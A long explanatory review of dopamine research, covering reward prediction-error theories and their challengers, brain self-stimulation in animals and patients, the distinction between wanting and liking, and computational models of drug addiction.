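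The prediction-error account can be kept if the brain tracks several values instead of one, with different neurons computing errors for different features of a reward. *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond* argues that such generalised errors can explain the ramps, the responses to movement and sensation, and dopamine's influence on choice, but grants that other findings seem to need a different theory. Some of the variety in findings also comes from where in the brain researchers record. Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues (2026), in *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, recorded at several sites at once and found that dopamine in the striatum mostly followed reward errors, whereas in the prefrontal cortex and amygdala it depended more on how intense a stimulus was.

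These additions make the account harder to refute, because a theorist can propose another value for each unexplained response. They still tie every error to some feature of a reward.

### Learning with no reward present

Dopamine also helps animals learn about events that have no value, which makes it hard to tie dopamine to value. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned that one event followed another. Across three experiments, the rats learned what each cue led to, whether that was food or another neutral cue. The earlier cues did not become attractive in themselves, although they should have if the dopamine bursts added value to whatever came before them.

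In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) reversed the usual order by giving rats the reward before the cue. The rats learned both to associate the cue with the reward and to treat it as a sign that the reward would not come. Silencing dopamine neurons between the reward and the cue abolished both kinds of learning.

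These interventions do not show whether dopamine signals an error about neutral events or merely has to be present for learning. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine release directly. Fourteen rats heard sound A followed by sound B, and sound C followed by sound D, with no food. At first all four sounds triggered dopamine release. The responses shrank with repetition, as they would if novelty were wearing off, but they shrank faster and further for B and D, which the rats could predict.

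Two more groups of rats helped to rule out simpler explanations. In one group, the researchers reversed the order of each pair, so that B preceded A and D preceded C, and the responses to B and D returned at once. In the other, they swapped the second sounds, so that D followed A and B followed C. The responses to B and D rose again even though both sounds still came second, so the signal depended on which sound the rats expected.

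The researchers then paired B with food in the original group, and recordings from the same sites showed ordinary reward prediction errors. In the final test, control rats went to the food port more often for A than for C, although neither sound had come before food. These rats had apparently combined the facts that A leads to B and B leads to food. Rats with a silenced orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, still distinguished B from D but treated A and C alike.

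The dopamine response to A and C did not grow with training, unlike the response to a cue for food. Costa and colleagues use this to answer a possible defence of reward errors, that new sounds are rewarding because they might carry useful information. In the final test, however, the control rats' dopamine response was about equal for A and C even though their behaviour differed, which the researchers had not expected.

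### Searching backwards for causes

In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) propose a rival theory that does not use reward prediction errors. In this theory, an animal learns mainly by searching its memory for what came before an important event, such as the arrival of food, and dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning.

Looking forwards and looking backwards can give very different answers. Imagine a tone that sounds 100 times, and food that comes 10 times, always just after a tone. Looking back, every delivery of food followed a tone, so the backward association is 1. Looking forward, only a tenth of the tones led to food. An animal can work out the second figure from the first:

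chance of food after a tone = share of food preceded by a tone × (number of food deliveries ÷ number of tones) = 1 × 10/100 = 0.1

Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests in mice for which the two theories made different predictions. In the simplest, previously untested mice received drops of sugar water at random moments, on average every 12 seconds. Their dopamine responses grew with experience in every mouse. If dopamine signaled reward prediction errors, the first drops should have produced the largest responses, because the mice had no reason to expect them. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not have to learn that sugar was good. Responses were also larger after longer waits, whereas the prediction-error theory implies larger responses to drops that come sooner than expected.

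In the other tests, which used cues, dopamine responded to a cue for sugar long before the mice began to lick in anticipation. When the researchers lengthened the wait between cue and sugar from 3 to 9 seconds, the mice adjusted their licking, but the dopamine response to the cue did not shrink, although discounting would require it to. When two cues in a row led to sugar, the responses to both rose together, whereas under the standard rule, value spreads back from the later cue to the earlier one.

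Jeong and colleagues concede that some unusual assumption about how mice divide time into states might reconcile the standard rule with their results. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) make this kind of argument in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. Their mice learned that an odour led to water three times in four. Some mice then got extra water without warning, while others got the same extra water after a different odour. In both groups, half of all the water now followed the original odour, so the backward association was the same. But licking for that odour fell only in the mice given water without warning, and their dopamine response to it fell much more than the other group's.

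The learning rule can explain the difference if the gap between trials also has a value. The error when the odour appears is γV(odour) − V(waiting). Suppose the first term is 0.7. If unannounced water raises the value of waiting from 0.1 to 0.3, the error drops from 0.6 to 0.4, although the odour predicts water as well as before. Extra water that follows its own odour raises the value of waiting less, because a waiting mouse expects the odour first and the water later. In the model that worked best, the mouse holds a changing belief about whether the next trial is near.

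Qian and colleagues designed those states by hand, and critics could object that they chose the ones that worked. So they also trained neural networks that received only the odours and water and learned from prediction errors. The networks developed similar states on their own and reproduced most of the dopamine data. A commentary, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), presents the results as support for the prediction-error account against recent challenges.

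The challengers have since produced new evidence in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026). They taught mice that each of two tones led to sugar half the time, then played the first tone without sugar until the mice stopped responding to it. Mice that heard only this tone during that phase relearned the association within a few trials once sugar returned. Other mice also heard the second tone during that phase, still paired with sugar. They relearned the first tone as slowly as they had originally learned it, and 40% never relearned it. If animals learn by looking back from a reward to what preceded it, each delivery of sugar without the first tone would have weakened the link between sugar and that tone. Suppressing dopamine when the sugar arrived prevented the loss.

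In another group, the mice received sugar with the second tone only in later sessions, after they had stopped responding to the first tone. The old memory still faded. This is hard to explain with theories in which the mouse protects the old memory by deciding, when the sugar stops, that it has entered a new situation. Networks of the type Qian and colleagues used also failed to reproduce the results of the first two groups.

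In the simple rule, each pairing closes a fixed fraction of the gap between expectation and reward, no matter how far apart the rewards come. But *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that when rewards come ten times further apart, each one produces about ten times as much learning. Packing more rewards into an hour therefore does not speed up learning overall.

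Neither side's account explains all these results. Their agreement that dopamine helps cause learning matters more for the learning claim. They disagree about whether dopamine helps animals learn how much reward to expect, what will happen next, or what caused the reward. Only the first is a learned value in the sense the simple rule requires.

### When an outcome loses its worth

Outcome devaluation experiments give independent evidence that animals know what their actions lead to. After Adams and Dickinson's rats came to associate a lever's pellets with nausea, they pressed the lever less from the start of testing. A stored value for pressing would not explain this drop.

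Dopamine responses can change just as quickly. Dudhabhate and Costa cite work in which devaluing a particular reward immediately reduced the dopamine response to the stimulus paired with it. In the procedure with paired neutral sounds, rats likewise respond less to sound A if the food at the end of the chain has lost its appeal, even though they have never experienced A and food together.

A model of the task also helps when rewards change without notice. Qü, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning*, let mice choose between two ports. One gave water 75% of the time and the other gave none, and the good port occasionally changed sides without a signal. After practice, the mice switched within two or three choices of a change. A mouse that knows exactly one port is good at any time can infer from a few failures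 that the other port is now the good one, before trying it. Models that updated beliefs in this way fitted both the choices and the dopamine measurements better than simple reinforcement learning did.

So prediction errors can also come from a model-based learner. An animal can use a model of the world to calculate what it expects, then learn from the difference between that expectation and what happens. The overtrained rats that kept pressing for pellets they no longer wanted show that animals also act on stored habits.

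### Prediction errors in people

Researchers can rarely record dopamine directly in people, so most human evidence comes from brain scans and drugs. In 2006 Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues had volunteers choose between symbols that differed in how often they paid money. Some volunteers took L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine, and others took haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors. The L-DOPA group chose the better-paying symbols more often than the haloperidol group, and activity in their striatum tracked prediction errors more strongly. The groups showed no such difference in learning to avoid losses. This is causal evidence, but the drugs act for hours throughout the brain, so they cannot isolate the effect of a dopamine burst that lasts a fifth of a second.

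In a study published in 2016, Kenneth Kishida and colleagues measured dopamine in 17 people with Parkinson's disease, who played an investment game during surgery to implant electrodes. Dopamine levels reflected both the reward prediction error and how the player's result compared with what a different bet would have brought. A win could therefore lower dopamine if the player had bet too little. The basic rule uses only the reward a learner receives, so these players were using knowledge of how the game worked.

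People may appear to learn by reinforcement when they are simply remembering. Anne Collins, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has studied this with a task in which people learn by trial and error which of three keys goes with each picture. They have between two and six pictures to learn at a time. A learner that only makes small adjustments to stored values should need about the same number of attempts per picture, however many pictures there are. But people with two or three pictures get nearly everything right after one or two attempts, and they learn more slowly as the number grows. We would expect this pattern if they were holding the answers in *working memory*, the small, short-lived store people use to keep a telephone number in mind.

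Collins at first explained the data by combining working memory with slower reinforcement learning. Her 2025 reanalysis of seven data sets, with almost 600 participants, casts doubt on the role of reinforcement learning. In the model that fitted best, the slow process was a habit that strengthened the link between a picture and whichever key a person had pressed, even when the key was wrong. People learning many pictures repeated their mistakes more than a reinforcement learner should. The habit usually ended up correct because working memory had guided many of the early choices to the right key, and people repeated those choices.

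The action prediction errors in mice may be a biological counterpart to Collins's model, since they also strengthen repeated choices regardless of reward. Both need a second process to track which choices are rewarded. Reward prediction errors fill this role in the mice, and working memory fills it in Collins's task.

Her result is limited because each picture in the task has one right key and the feedback is always accurate, so remembering a single success is enough. Memory helps less when a good choice is rewarded only some of the time, as in the L-DOPA experiment, or when learning takes months. The result also doesn't refute the broad form of the learning claim, because feedback still determines what people come to do in the task. But it weakens the common inference that if a reinforcement-learning formula fits someone's choices, their brain is computing that formula.

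### Teaching signals and goals

Even if every dopamine burst were a pure reward prediction error, that would not establish the aim claim. In the learning rule, the agent maximises reward, and the error only corrects its estimates. A hungry monkey drinks juice that it fully expects, even though the juice causes no burst. If monkeys sought the bursts, meals should lose their appeal as they became predictable. The recordings also do not show what makes juice rewarding, because the error is calculated from a reward signal that has to come from somewhere else.

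The rats in the laser experiment complicate this. After the main tests, Steinberg and colleagues let them poke their noses into a hole that switched on their dopamine neurons. The rats learned to do it even though they got no sugar or anything else for it. This could be a simple form of wireheading, or it could be ordinary learning from a false prediction error, which some researchers think addictive drugs also produce. Each poke triggers a burst of dopamine activity, which raises the learned value of poking, so the rat pokes again. On that account, the rat need not enjoy the stimulation or have it as a goal, though some researchers believe that dopamine also makes an animal want whatever a cue predicts.

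## Animals and patients who can stimulate their own brains

When rats poked their noses into a hole to switch on their own dopamine neurons with a laser, they were doing what a rat had first done with electric current in 1953. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (Pallikaras and Shizgal, 2022) describes how the psychologist James Olds noticed that a rat with an electrode in its brain kept returning to the part of an open area where it had received a current. He and his colleagues quickly built an apparatus that let the rat trigger the current itself, and the rat worked energetically and persistently to get it.

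Olds and Peter Milner published the result in 1954. They reported a rate of 1,920 presses an hour, about one every two seconds, according to The Next Web's popular history *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021). The current brought no food, water or mate, so the rats were exploiting a reward source in the strict sense. The term "wireheading" also traces back to this work, through a science-fiction story that Larry Niven published in 1969.

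Olds later found that some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for a whole day. Rats also crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever, and they tolerated stronger shocks for it than hungry rats did for food.

Rats press especially vigorously for current in the medial forebrain bundle, a cable of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus. Brief electrical pulses mostly excite the bundle's thicker fibres, which do not release dopamine, although many people came to believe that the current was rewarding because it excited dopamine fibres there. Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022), in *Dopamine and Beyond*, argue that the thicker fibres carry their own reward signal, which joins the signal from dopamine neurons only at a later stage.

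Evidence that electrical stimulation does not act only through dopamine neurons comes from rats that had to weigh the strength of the stimulation against the work needed to get it. When rats worked for electric current, drugs that altered dopamine changed how much work they would do, but in 27 of 32 rats did not change how strong the current had to be. When rats worked for light that activated their dopamine neurons, a drug that boosted dopamine changed both how much work they would do and how strong the light had to be. If the current acted only through dopamine neurons, the drugs should have had the same effects in both cases. The electrode experiments therefore concern reward circuits in general, and only the later experiments with light test dopamine neurons specifically.

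### Did the rats starve themselves?

No rats died in the original experiments of the 1950s, according to The Next Web, but a rumour soon spread that rats regularly pressed the lever until they starved. The main source of the story is an experiment that Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy published in 1965. Their rats could press a lever for food for only about an hour a day. The researchers then added a second lever that delivered brain stimulation during the same hour. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour pressing for stimulation that they ate too little to survive. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, further forward in the brain, kept eating.

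The starvation was real, but it depended on where the electrode was and on a schedule in which time spent on stimulation was taken from the day's only meal. In 1964 Eliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer reported on rats that had food, water and a stimulation lever around the clock. These rats pressed the lever a great deal, but they also ate, slept and kept up their weight.

The rats may have starved because the current made them feel full. The Next Web mentions a 1971 study that ruled this out and still found that stimulation could displace eating to the point of starvation. The same history traces a more exaggerated story, about a dolphin that "delighted himself to death" in a pool with the switch connected. The dolphin more likely died of a seizure, because the experimenter had hammered the electrode in.

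### Satiation, choice and shocks

Hunger fades as an animal eats, which limits how much food it will work for. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) tested whether dopamine stimulation has a similar limit. They gave eight mice a light-sensitive protein in the dopamine neurons of one midbrain region. The mice were neither hungry nor thirsty. Each press of a lever brought five seconds of stimulation, and the mice quickly learned to press, unlike four control mice that lacked the protein. The eight mice had two one-hour sessions, separated by a break of about five minutes, and pressed as much in the second hour as in the first.

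The mice still did not take all the stimulation they could get. When the number of presses needed for each stimulation rose from one to three and then five, four mice pressed more and ended up with about the same number of stimulations as before. Rossi and colleagues suggest that the mice were regulating their rate of stimulation. A learner that simply maximised reward would have no reason to settle on a particular rate unless pressing had some drawback. Pressing clearly did have one, because the mice soon pressed less when the requirement went up by five presses after every stimulation.

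In *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards*, Pascoli, Python and colleagues (2026) let mice choose between dopamine stimulation and a drop of a tasty fat solution. The mice had not been deprived of food. The stimulation was either short (2 bursts of light) or long (30 bursts). In some tests, mice that chose the long stimulation risked a mild foot shock.

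| Choice | Mice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fat or short stimulation | 68 | 27 preferred fat, 13 preferred stimulation, 28 had no clear preference |
| Fat or long stimulation, after experience with the short one | 27 | 6 kept preferring fat, 14 switched to stimulation, 7 preferred stimulation throughout |
| Fat or long stimulation, once shocks were a risk | 27 | 18 switched from stimulation to fat, 9 stayed with stimulation |

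Most mice did not prefer the short stimulation to food, even though it activated the reward system directly. Mice that preferred stimulation and mice that preferred fat differed in their dopamine responses to the cues that announced each reward. These responses resemble learned values, and the response to the stimulation cue was larger in mice that preferred stimulation. The amount of dopamine released by the stimulation itself did not differ between the two groups.

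The laser, unlike food, triggers a burst however well the animal predicts it, so learned value might grow without limit. Pascoli and colleagues tested this by giving 29 mice more than 500 further trials with the short stimulation and the fat over about a month. The response to the cue did not grow, and mice that had shown no preference shifted slightly towards fat.

Mice differ more in how they respond to shocks. In 2018 Pascoli and colleagues reported that only a fraction of their mice persevered when stimulation came with electric shocks. The 2026 experiments included a similar test of 124 mice, with a shock at every third stimulation and no fat available. About half of the mice kept pressing, and the rest pressed much less.

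In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the difference. Their mice poked their noses into a hole to get three seconds of dopamine stimulation. After about two weeks of training, the mice had three daily sessions in which every third stimulation brought a half-second shock. In the first experiment, 19 mice carried on and 19 gave up. The two groups reacted equally fast to a hot plate, so the persistent mice were probably not less sensitive to pain. Both groups were also willing to work about equally hard when stimulation took more and more effort to earn. However, the persistent mice had already taken more stimulation during training.

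The researchers found that the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that helps animals detect and react to threats, responded less in the persistent mice during the sessions with shocks. When they suppressed the region with a drug in another group of 20 mice, the number of persistent mice rose from 6 to 16. Stimulating it in a different group of 24 had a weaker opposite effect, reducing the number from 12 to 7. Suppressing the region did not make mice work harder for stimulation when there were no shocks. So the brain's response to danger normally helps hold back this kind of exploitation, and weakening that response can increase it without making the reward any larger.

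The share of persistent mice varies, even within the same study. It ranged from 30% to 50% between groups in Yang's experiments. In a similar test with cocaine, *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* (2022) counted 8 persistent mice out of 35.

### Patients with a button

In the early 1950s, Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began recording how patients with severe illnesses such as schizophrenia and epilepsy responded to electrodes deep in their brains. In the 1960s he gave some of them buttons to stimulate their own brains. They reported intense pleasure and an overwhelming urge to press again, and one said the sensation was "better than sex", according to The Next Web.

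In Heath's own account from 1963, a man with epilepsy, known as B-10, could press buttons to stimulate several parts of his brain. The septal button made him feel that he was building up to an orgasm, but he could not reach it. He most often pressed a button connected to an electrode in the thalamus, although it made him irritable. He explained that it almost brought back a memory, and that he kept pressing to try to grasp it.

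About a decade later a young man known as B-19 pressed his button as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the experimenters disconnected him. Heath was trying to make him heterosexual by stimulating his brain while exposing him to heterosexual material, and also arranged for him to have sex with a female prostitute. Heath convinced himself that the treatment had worked, but there is no evidence that it did. Gay rights campaigners condemned the work when the press reported it.

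Another ethical problem was that Heath gave healthy people transfusions of blood from people with schizophrenia to see whether they would develop symptoms. He claimed that they did, but other scientists could not reproduce the result. His patients with electrodes were seriously ill and depended on him for treatment, so it is doubtful that they could freely refuse an experiment or contradict him about what they felt. Their reports are therefore weak evidence, particularly where they agree with what Heath hoped to find. B-10's story about the memory is more credible in this respect, since Heath was looking for evidence of pleasure and had little reason to invent it.

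In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. She found that stimulation also produced erotic sensations. At the worst point she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial and tampered with the device to strengthen the stimulation. At times she begged her family to limit her access to it, but each time she soon demanded it back.

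Her case resembles the rats' behaviour more closely than any of Heath's cases does. Portenoy and colleagues published this single case because it was unusual, so we cannot infer from it how many people with such an electrode would behave like this.

### Wanting and liking

Olds and others called the sites they had found "pleasure centers", and most neuroscientists who studied emotion still described dopamine as a source of pleasure throughout the 1990s. Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, believed this too until his own experiments changed his mind in the late 1980s. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) separates liking from wanting, two processes that usually occur together. Liking is the pleasure of receiving a reward. Wanting, as he and his colleague Terry Robinson use the word, is a surge of motivation towards a reward, usually set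 off by a cue or a vivid thought of it. A person can want something in this sense without thinking it worth having.

Rats can't rate their pleasure, so Berridge measures liking from their facial reactions. Human babies lick their lips and move their tongues rhythmically when they taste something sweet, and gape and shake their heads when they taste something bitter. Rats make some of the same movements. An experimenter can put a solution directly into a rat's mouth through a small tube, and so observe the reaction even in a rat that would never look for food.

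Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine no longer tried to eat but reacted to sweetness as before. An electrode that promoted dopamine release made other rats eat intensely without showing more signs of liking. When researchers injected opioids or certain other chemicals into particular spots of about a cubic millimetre, these signs rose to two or three times the normal level, but dopamine injected into the same spots did not increase them.

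Drugs that block dopamine receptors reduced how much more food or drugs volunteers said they wanted, but did not reduce their ratings of how pleasant these were. L-DOPA, which raises dopamine, does not make ordinary people report more pleasure. These reports partly answer the concern that a rat's facial movements could be reflexes that have little to do with pleasure.

Wanting also differs from a stored value. In one of Berridge's experiments, rats learned that when a metal lever came out of the wall, a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea would follow. They shrank away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to deplete the rats of sodium, a condition the animals had never experienced. The next time the lever appeared, the rats jumped on it and nibbled it, although they had not yet tasted salt in their new state. Every earlier squirt had been disgusting, so a value learned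 from those experiences would have kept them away. A model-based learner could perhaps have approached the lever, but only if it could work out how rewarding salt would be in a state it had never experienced.

The distinction helps explain a puzzle from the 1960s, when researchers found that the electrodes rats worked to turn on could also make them suddenly start eating, drinking or mating. According to the leading theory of the time, hunger was unpleasant and reward came from reducing it, so a current that made a rat seek food should have been a punishment. If the electrode instead triggers wanting, it can draw the rat both to food and back to the lever. *Introducing the PLOS ONE Collection on the neuroscience of reward* (2020) describes a newer experiment with a similar result, in which Urstadt and Berridge used light to stimulate one part of rats' hypothalamus. The stimulation made the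 rats eat, and with repetition they increasingly worked for it.

On this reading, a rat may press for hours because each pulse renews its urge to press, whether or not it enjoys the stimulation. This fits the *priming effect*, in which a rat that has just received stimulation works much harder for more. It also fits a finding in *Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement* (2024). Rats whose dopamine stimulation came with a sensory cue made many more pokes while the laser was already on, although these pokes earned nothing.

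Rossi and colleagues tested the pleasure explanation more directly. For six sessions, four mice could keep the laser on by holding the lever down. If the stimulation felt good, they should have learned to hold it down longer, but their presses became shorter. The researchers concede that the pleasure might come later, or from the drop in dopamine when the stimulation stops.

Whether an animal seeks stimulation can depend on how the animal gets it. Cole, Robinson and Berridge (2018), in *Optogenetic self-stimulation in the nucleus accumbens*, used a laser to stimulate cells that respond to dopamine. In some mice, the laser stimulated one type of these cells, known as D2. These mice touched a metal spout to turn on the laser about 60 times per half-hour on average. In another test, the laser came on whenever a mouse moved in a particular corner of the box. By the third day, seven of nine mice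 with D2 stimulation were avoiding that corner or leaving it quickly. When the researchers returned these mice to the spout, they worked for the stimulation again.

Heath's patient B-10 is easier to understand in these terms, since he pressed most for a sensation that annoyed him. The woman with the pain electrode reported erotic sensations, so she probably liked the stimulation somewhat. But she also asked her family to take the device away, and an urge that conflicted with what she wanted on reflection explains that better than pleasure alone does.

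Berridge also cites a man who, when doctors first turned on an electrode in his nucleus accumbens, remarked that he was in Cologne and had never seen its famous cathedral. He went to see it the day after the operation. A woman with an electrode in a different area became extremely talkative and, according to her doctors, fell in love with two neurologists. Stimulation increased these patients' motivation, but their interest was in a cathedral and other people, and neither showed signs of seeking more stimulation.

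### Is the stimulation the goal?

Thorndike's law of effect holds that actions followed by satisfying results become more likely to be repeated. If this law fully explains self-stimulation, an animal could press a lever thousands of times without having stimulation as its goal. Self-stimulation would then support the claim that animals learn from reward, but not the claim that they aim for it.

Several findings count against the idea that the mice were acting out of blind habit. Cole and colleagues moved the spout twice in nine days, and mice with the light-sensitive protein in D1 cells, the other main type, found it within about a minute each time. These mice averaged more than 500 touches per half-hour, although a few very active mice accounted for much of that, and the median was below 80 on each of the first seven days. When the researchers turned the laser off but kept the sound that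 had always accompanied it, touches fell to about a tenth of the previous day's total. By comparison, Adams's overtrained rats kept pressing for pellets that had become repellent.

Rossi and colleagues likewise saw pressing collapse when the laser stopped, faster than it usually does when food stops. Pressing also declined, though more slowly, when stimulation came automatically every ten seconds and each press delayed it. These mice were sensitive to the effects of their presses. But the sudden collapse without the laser could also mean that each pulse had been supplying the urge for the next press, so it doesn't clearly show that the animals were thinking about stimulation.

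Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons*, tested whether a sound can make rats expect a particular reward. The rats first learned that one sound meant sugar pellets and another meant one second of dopamine neuron stimulation. They separately learned to press one lever for pellets and another for stimulation. The researchers then played the sounds with both levers present but gave no rewards. If a sound brings a particular reward to mind, the rat should press the lever that used to produce that reward. If the sound has only acquired a general value, the rat should press both levers more.

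For six of the rats, the laser flashed 20 times per second, close to the fastest rate at which dopamine neurons fire during a natural prediction error. These rats pressed for stimulation when every press produced it, but not when it took an average of five or ten presses, although they kept working for pellets that took just as many. The sound for pellets made them press the pellet lever, but the sound for stimulation did not clearly change how much they pressed either lever.

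For five other rats, the laser flashed 50 times per second, well above the natural rate. These rats worked about as hard for stimulation as for food, and the sound that signaled stimulation made them press the stimulation lever in particular. The faster flashes released more dopamine because they made more of the neurons' firing happen at the start of the second, although the neurons did not fire more often over the whole second.

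In a blocking experiment similar to Steinberg's, the slower stimulation was still strong enough to make nine more rats learn that a new sound predicted food. When the researchers then made that particular food repellent, the rats responded less to the sound, so they had learned which food was coming. A burst of roughly natural strength could therefore help rats learn about food, even though they would not work hard for the burst itself.

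This is evidence against the idea that animals ordinarily seek their own dopamine bursts. It is weaker evidence against the aim claim as a whole, because a rat might seek the reward signal without seeking the prediction errors calculated from it. The slower stimulation also released less dopamine than a food pellet did, so it did not fully reproduce the effect of eating.

The faster stimulation did become a goal. Millard and colleagues interpret it as a distinct sensory event that rats learn to seek, much as they would a new food. Wireheading can therefore be a learned aim, but each rat learned it only after experimenters had stimulated its brain. Experiments on rats can't show whether an animal that understood its own reward system would look for a way to trigger it. The woman with the pain electrode did understand what her device did. She planned ways to get more stimulation, as we would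 expect if it had become her goal, but she also planned ways to be kept away from the device for the sake of other things she cared about.

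## Addictive drugs

Addictive drugs can stimulate the brain's reward system chemically, roughly as an implanted electrode does electrically. Cocaine blocks the removal of dopamine after neurons release it, nicotine excites dopamine neurons, and heroin acts on opioid receptors and raises dopamine indirectly. None of these effects requires the user to have eaten, found a mate or escaped danger, so drug-taking can be exploitation of a reward source in the strict sense. This is why people who compare humans to reinforcement learners often mention drugs first. But most people who try a drug do not become addicted to it, and a theory of addiction has to explain the users who stop as well as those who carry on. In an American survey from the early 1990s, about 32% of people who had ever smoked had at some time been dependent on tobacco, compared with 23% for heroin, 17% for cocaine and 15% for alcohol.

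### A prediction error that learning cannot cancel

Under the ordinary learning rule, a reward stops teaching once the learner fully expects it. The neuroscientist David Redish asked what would happen if a drug produced dopamine whether or not the user expected it. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, changed the rule as follows:

prediction error = the larger of [r + γV(next) − V(now) + D] and D

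D is the dopamine surge that the drug causes directly. For natural rewards D is 0, so Redish's formula gives the ordinary prediction error. For drugs the error never falls below D, so it is always positive.

Redish's simulated drug had an ordinary reward of 1 and a D of only 0.025. The table compares it with a natural reward of 1. Both start with a value of 0, the learning rate α is 0.1, and each trial ends with the reward, so V(next) is 0.

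| Number of pairings | Value of the natural reward | Value of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.668 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 1.037 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.162 |
| 500 | 1.000 | 2.162 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 3.412 |

For the first 35 pairings, the two are hard to tell apart. After that, the drug's value is above 1, and the ordinary part of the error would lower it. But the error cannot go below 0.025, so each further use raises the value by 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.0025. After 436 uses, the learner values the drug more than a natural reward twice as large.

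The drug's value rises endlessly in Redish's model because the error can never fall below D. If Redish had only added D to the error, the drug would have behaved like a slightly larger natural reward, and its value would have levelled off at 1.025. Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that values in the brain grow without limit, because the brain compensates for repeated doses. He ran another version in which each use reduced the effect of dopamine by 1%. Values stayed finite, and the simulated behaviour was similar.

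The model explains how casual use could become compulsive without withdrawal symptoms. It also produces what economists call inelastic demand, in which a buyer cuts back only a little when the price rises. Redish's simulated user took fewer doses as the cost rose, but the fall was about half as steep as for a natural reward. The user still chose a large enough natural reward over the drug. Redish suggested that this could explain why drug users in treatment respond to payment, and why payment works better early in an addiction than late.

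### Tests of the model

The model predicts that blocking will not occur with drugs. A drug would always produce a prediction error, so an animal should learn about every cue that comes with it, even if an earlier cue already predicts the drug.

In 2007 Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in rats that gave themselves cocaine. Once one cue predicted the drug, the rats learned little about a second cue, so blocking occurred with cocaine just as it does with food. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) kept most of Redish's idea but added a threshold that rewards have to exceed and that rises with long use. This version predicts blocking.

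Cocaine may also have been the wrong drug for the test, because it keeps dopamine in place for longer but does not make dopamine neurons fire in bursts, and can even reduce their firing. Nicotine does increase the bursts, so Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) compared it with food in 134 rats in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*. For ten days, some rats received a cue and the reward together, while others received them separately. A second cue then accompanied the reward for four days. Finally, the rats could press one lever to turn on the second cue or another that did nothing. A rat with no interest in the cue would make about half its presses on each lever.

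The rats showed blocking with food. They made 69% of their presses on the second cue's lever if only that cue predicted the reward, but 59% if the first cue already predicted it. With nicotine the figures were 55% and 57%. These do not differ reliably, but neither was clearly above half, so the rats may have learned too little about the second cue for blocking to show. The positive evidence against blocking with nicotine comes from the seven rats that had pressed most for the first nicotine cue, which made 74% of their presses for the second. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, counts this as a success for the model in a vulnerable minority, but seven rats selected after the fact are a small basis for that conclusion.

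Redish also describes a clearer failure of his model. Researchers trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. In the model, every dose adds to a lever's value, so the rats should have come to value the remaining lever more, but they did not. Many rats seem to keep the amount of cocaine in their bodies near a preferred level, pressing again as it wears off. Redish suggests that animals that are not addicted behave this way, and that the model's ever-growing value might describe the few that are addicted.

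There is better evidence for the prediction that a drug triggers dopamine twice after training, at the cue that announces it and again when the drug arrives. After the same training, a natural reward triggers dopamine only at the cue. Researchers have since recorded both of the drug's surges, though in different parts of the nucleus accumbens.

### Sensitised wanting

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed another explanation, *incentive sensitisation*, in 1993. They argued that repeated drug use makes the brain's system for wanting overreact, particularly to cues associated with the drug. The pleasure of the drug need not grow and may fade, so an addicted person can strongly want a drug they no longer much enjoy.

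In Redish's model, the urge grows with each dose, and only through learning. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) built a model in which wanting depends both on what an animal has learned about a cue and on the state of its brain when it meets the cue again. In a simplified version, wanting is the cue's learned value multiplied by a number, κ (kappa), that depends on the current brain state. If a cue has a value of 0.5 and κ rises from 1 to 3, wanting rises from 0.5 to 1.5, although the animal has learned nothing new. This could explain why stress or a single dose can revive an urge in someone who has not used a drug for months.

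Researchers usually took both theories to imply that dopamine neurons would respond more to drug cues than to cues for ordinary rewards. *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* (Lehmann, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested this by recording how the same neurons responded to both. Rats heard one tone before sugar water, another with an infusion of the opioid remifentanil, and a third that led to nothing. The 21 neurons in the main comparison responded about equally to the sugar and opioid tones. The rats later worked harder for the opioid than for the sugar, so the result was not due to the opioid being a weak reward.

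However, opioids had changed the neurons more generally. The neurons fired more at rest than those in rats that had never received the drug, and they also responded more to the tone that signaled sugar, to the sugar itself, and even to the tone that led to nothing.

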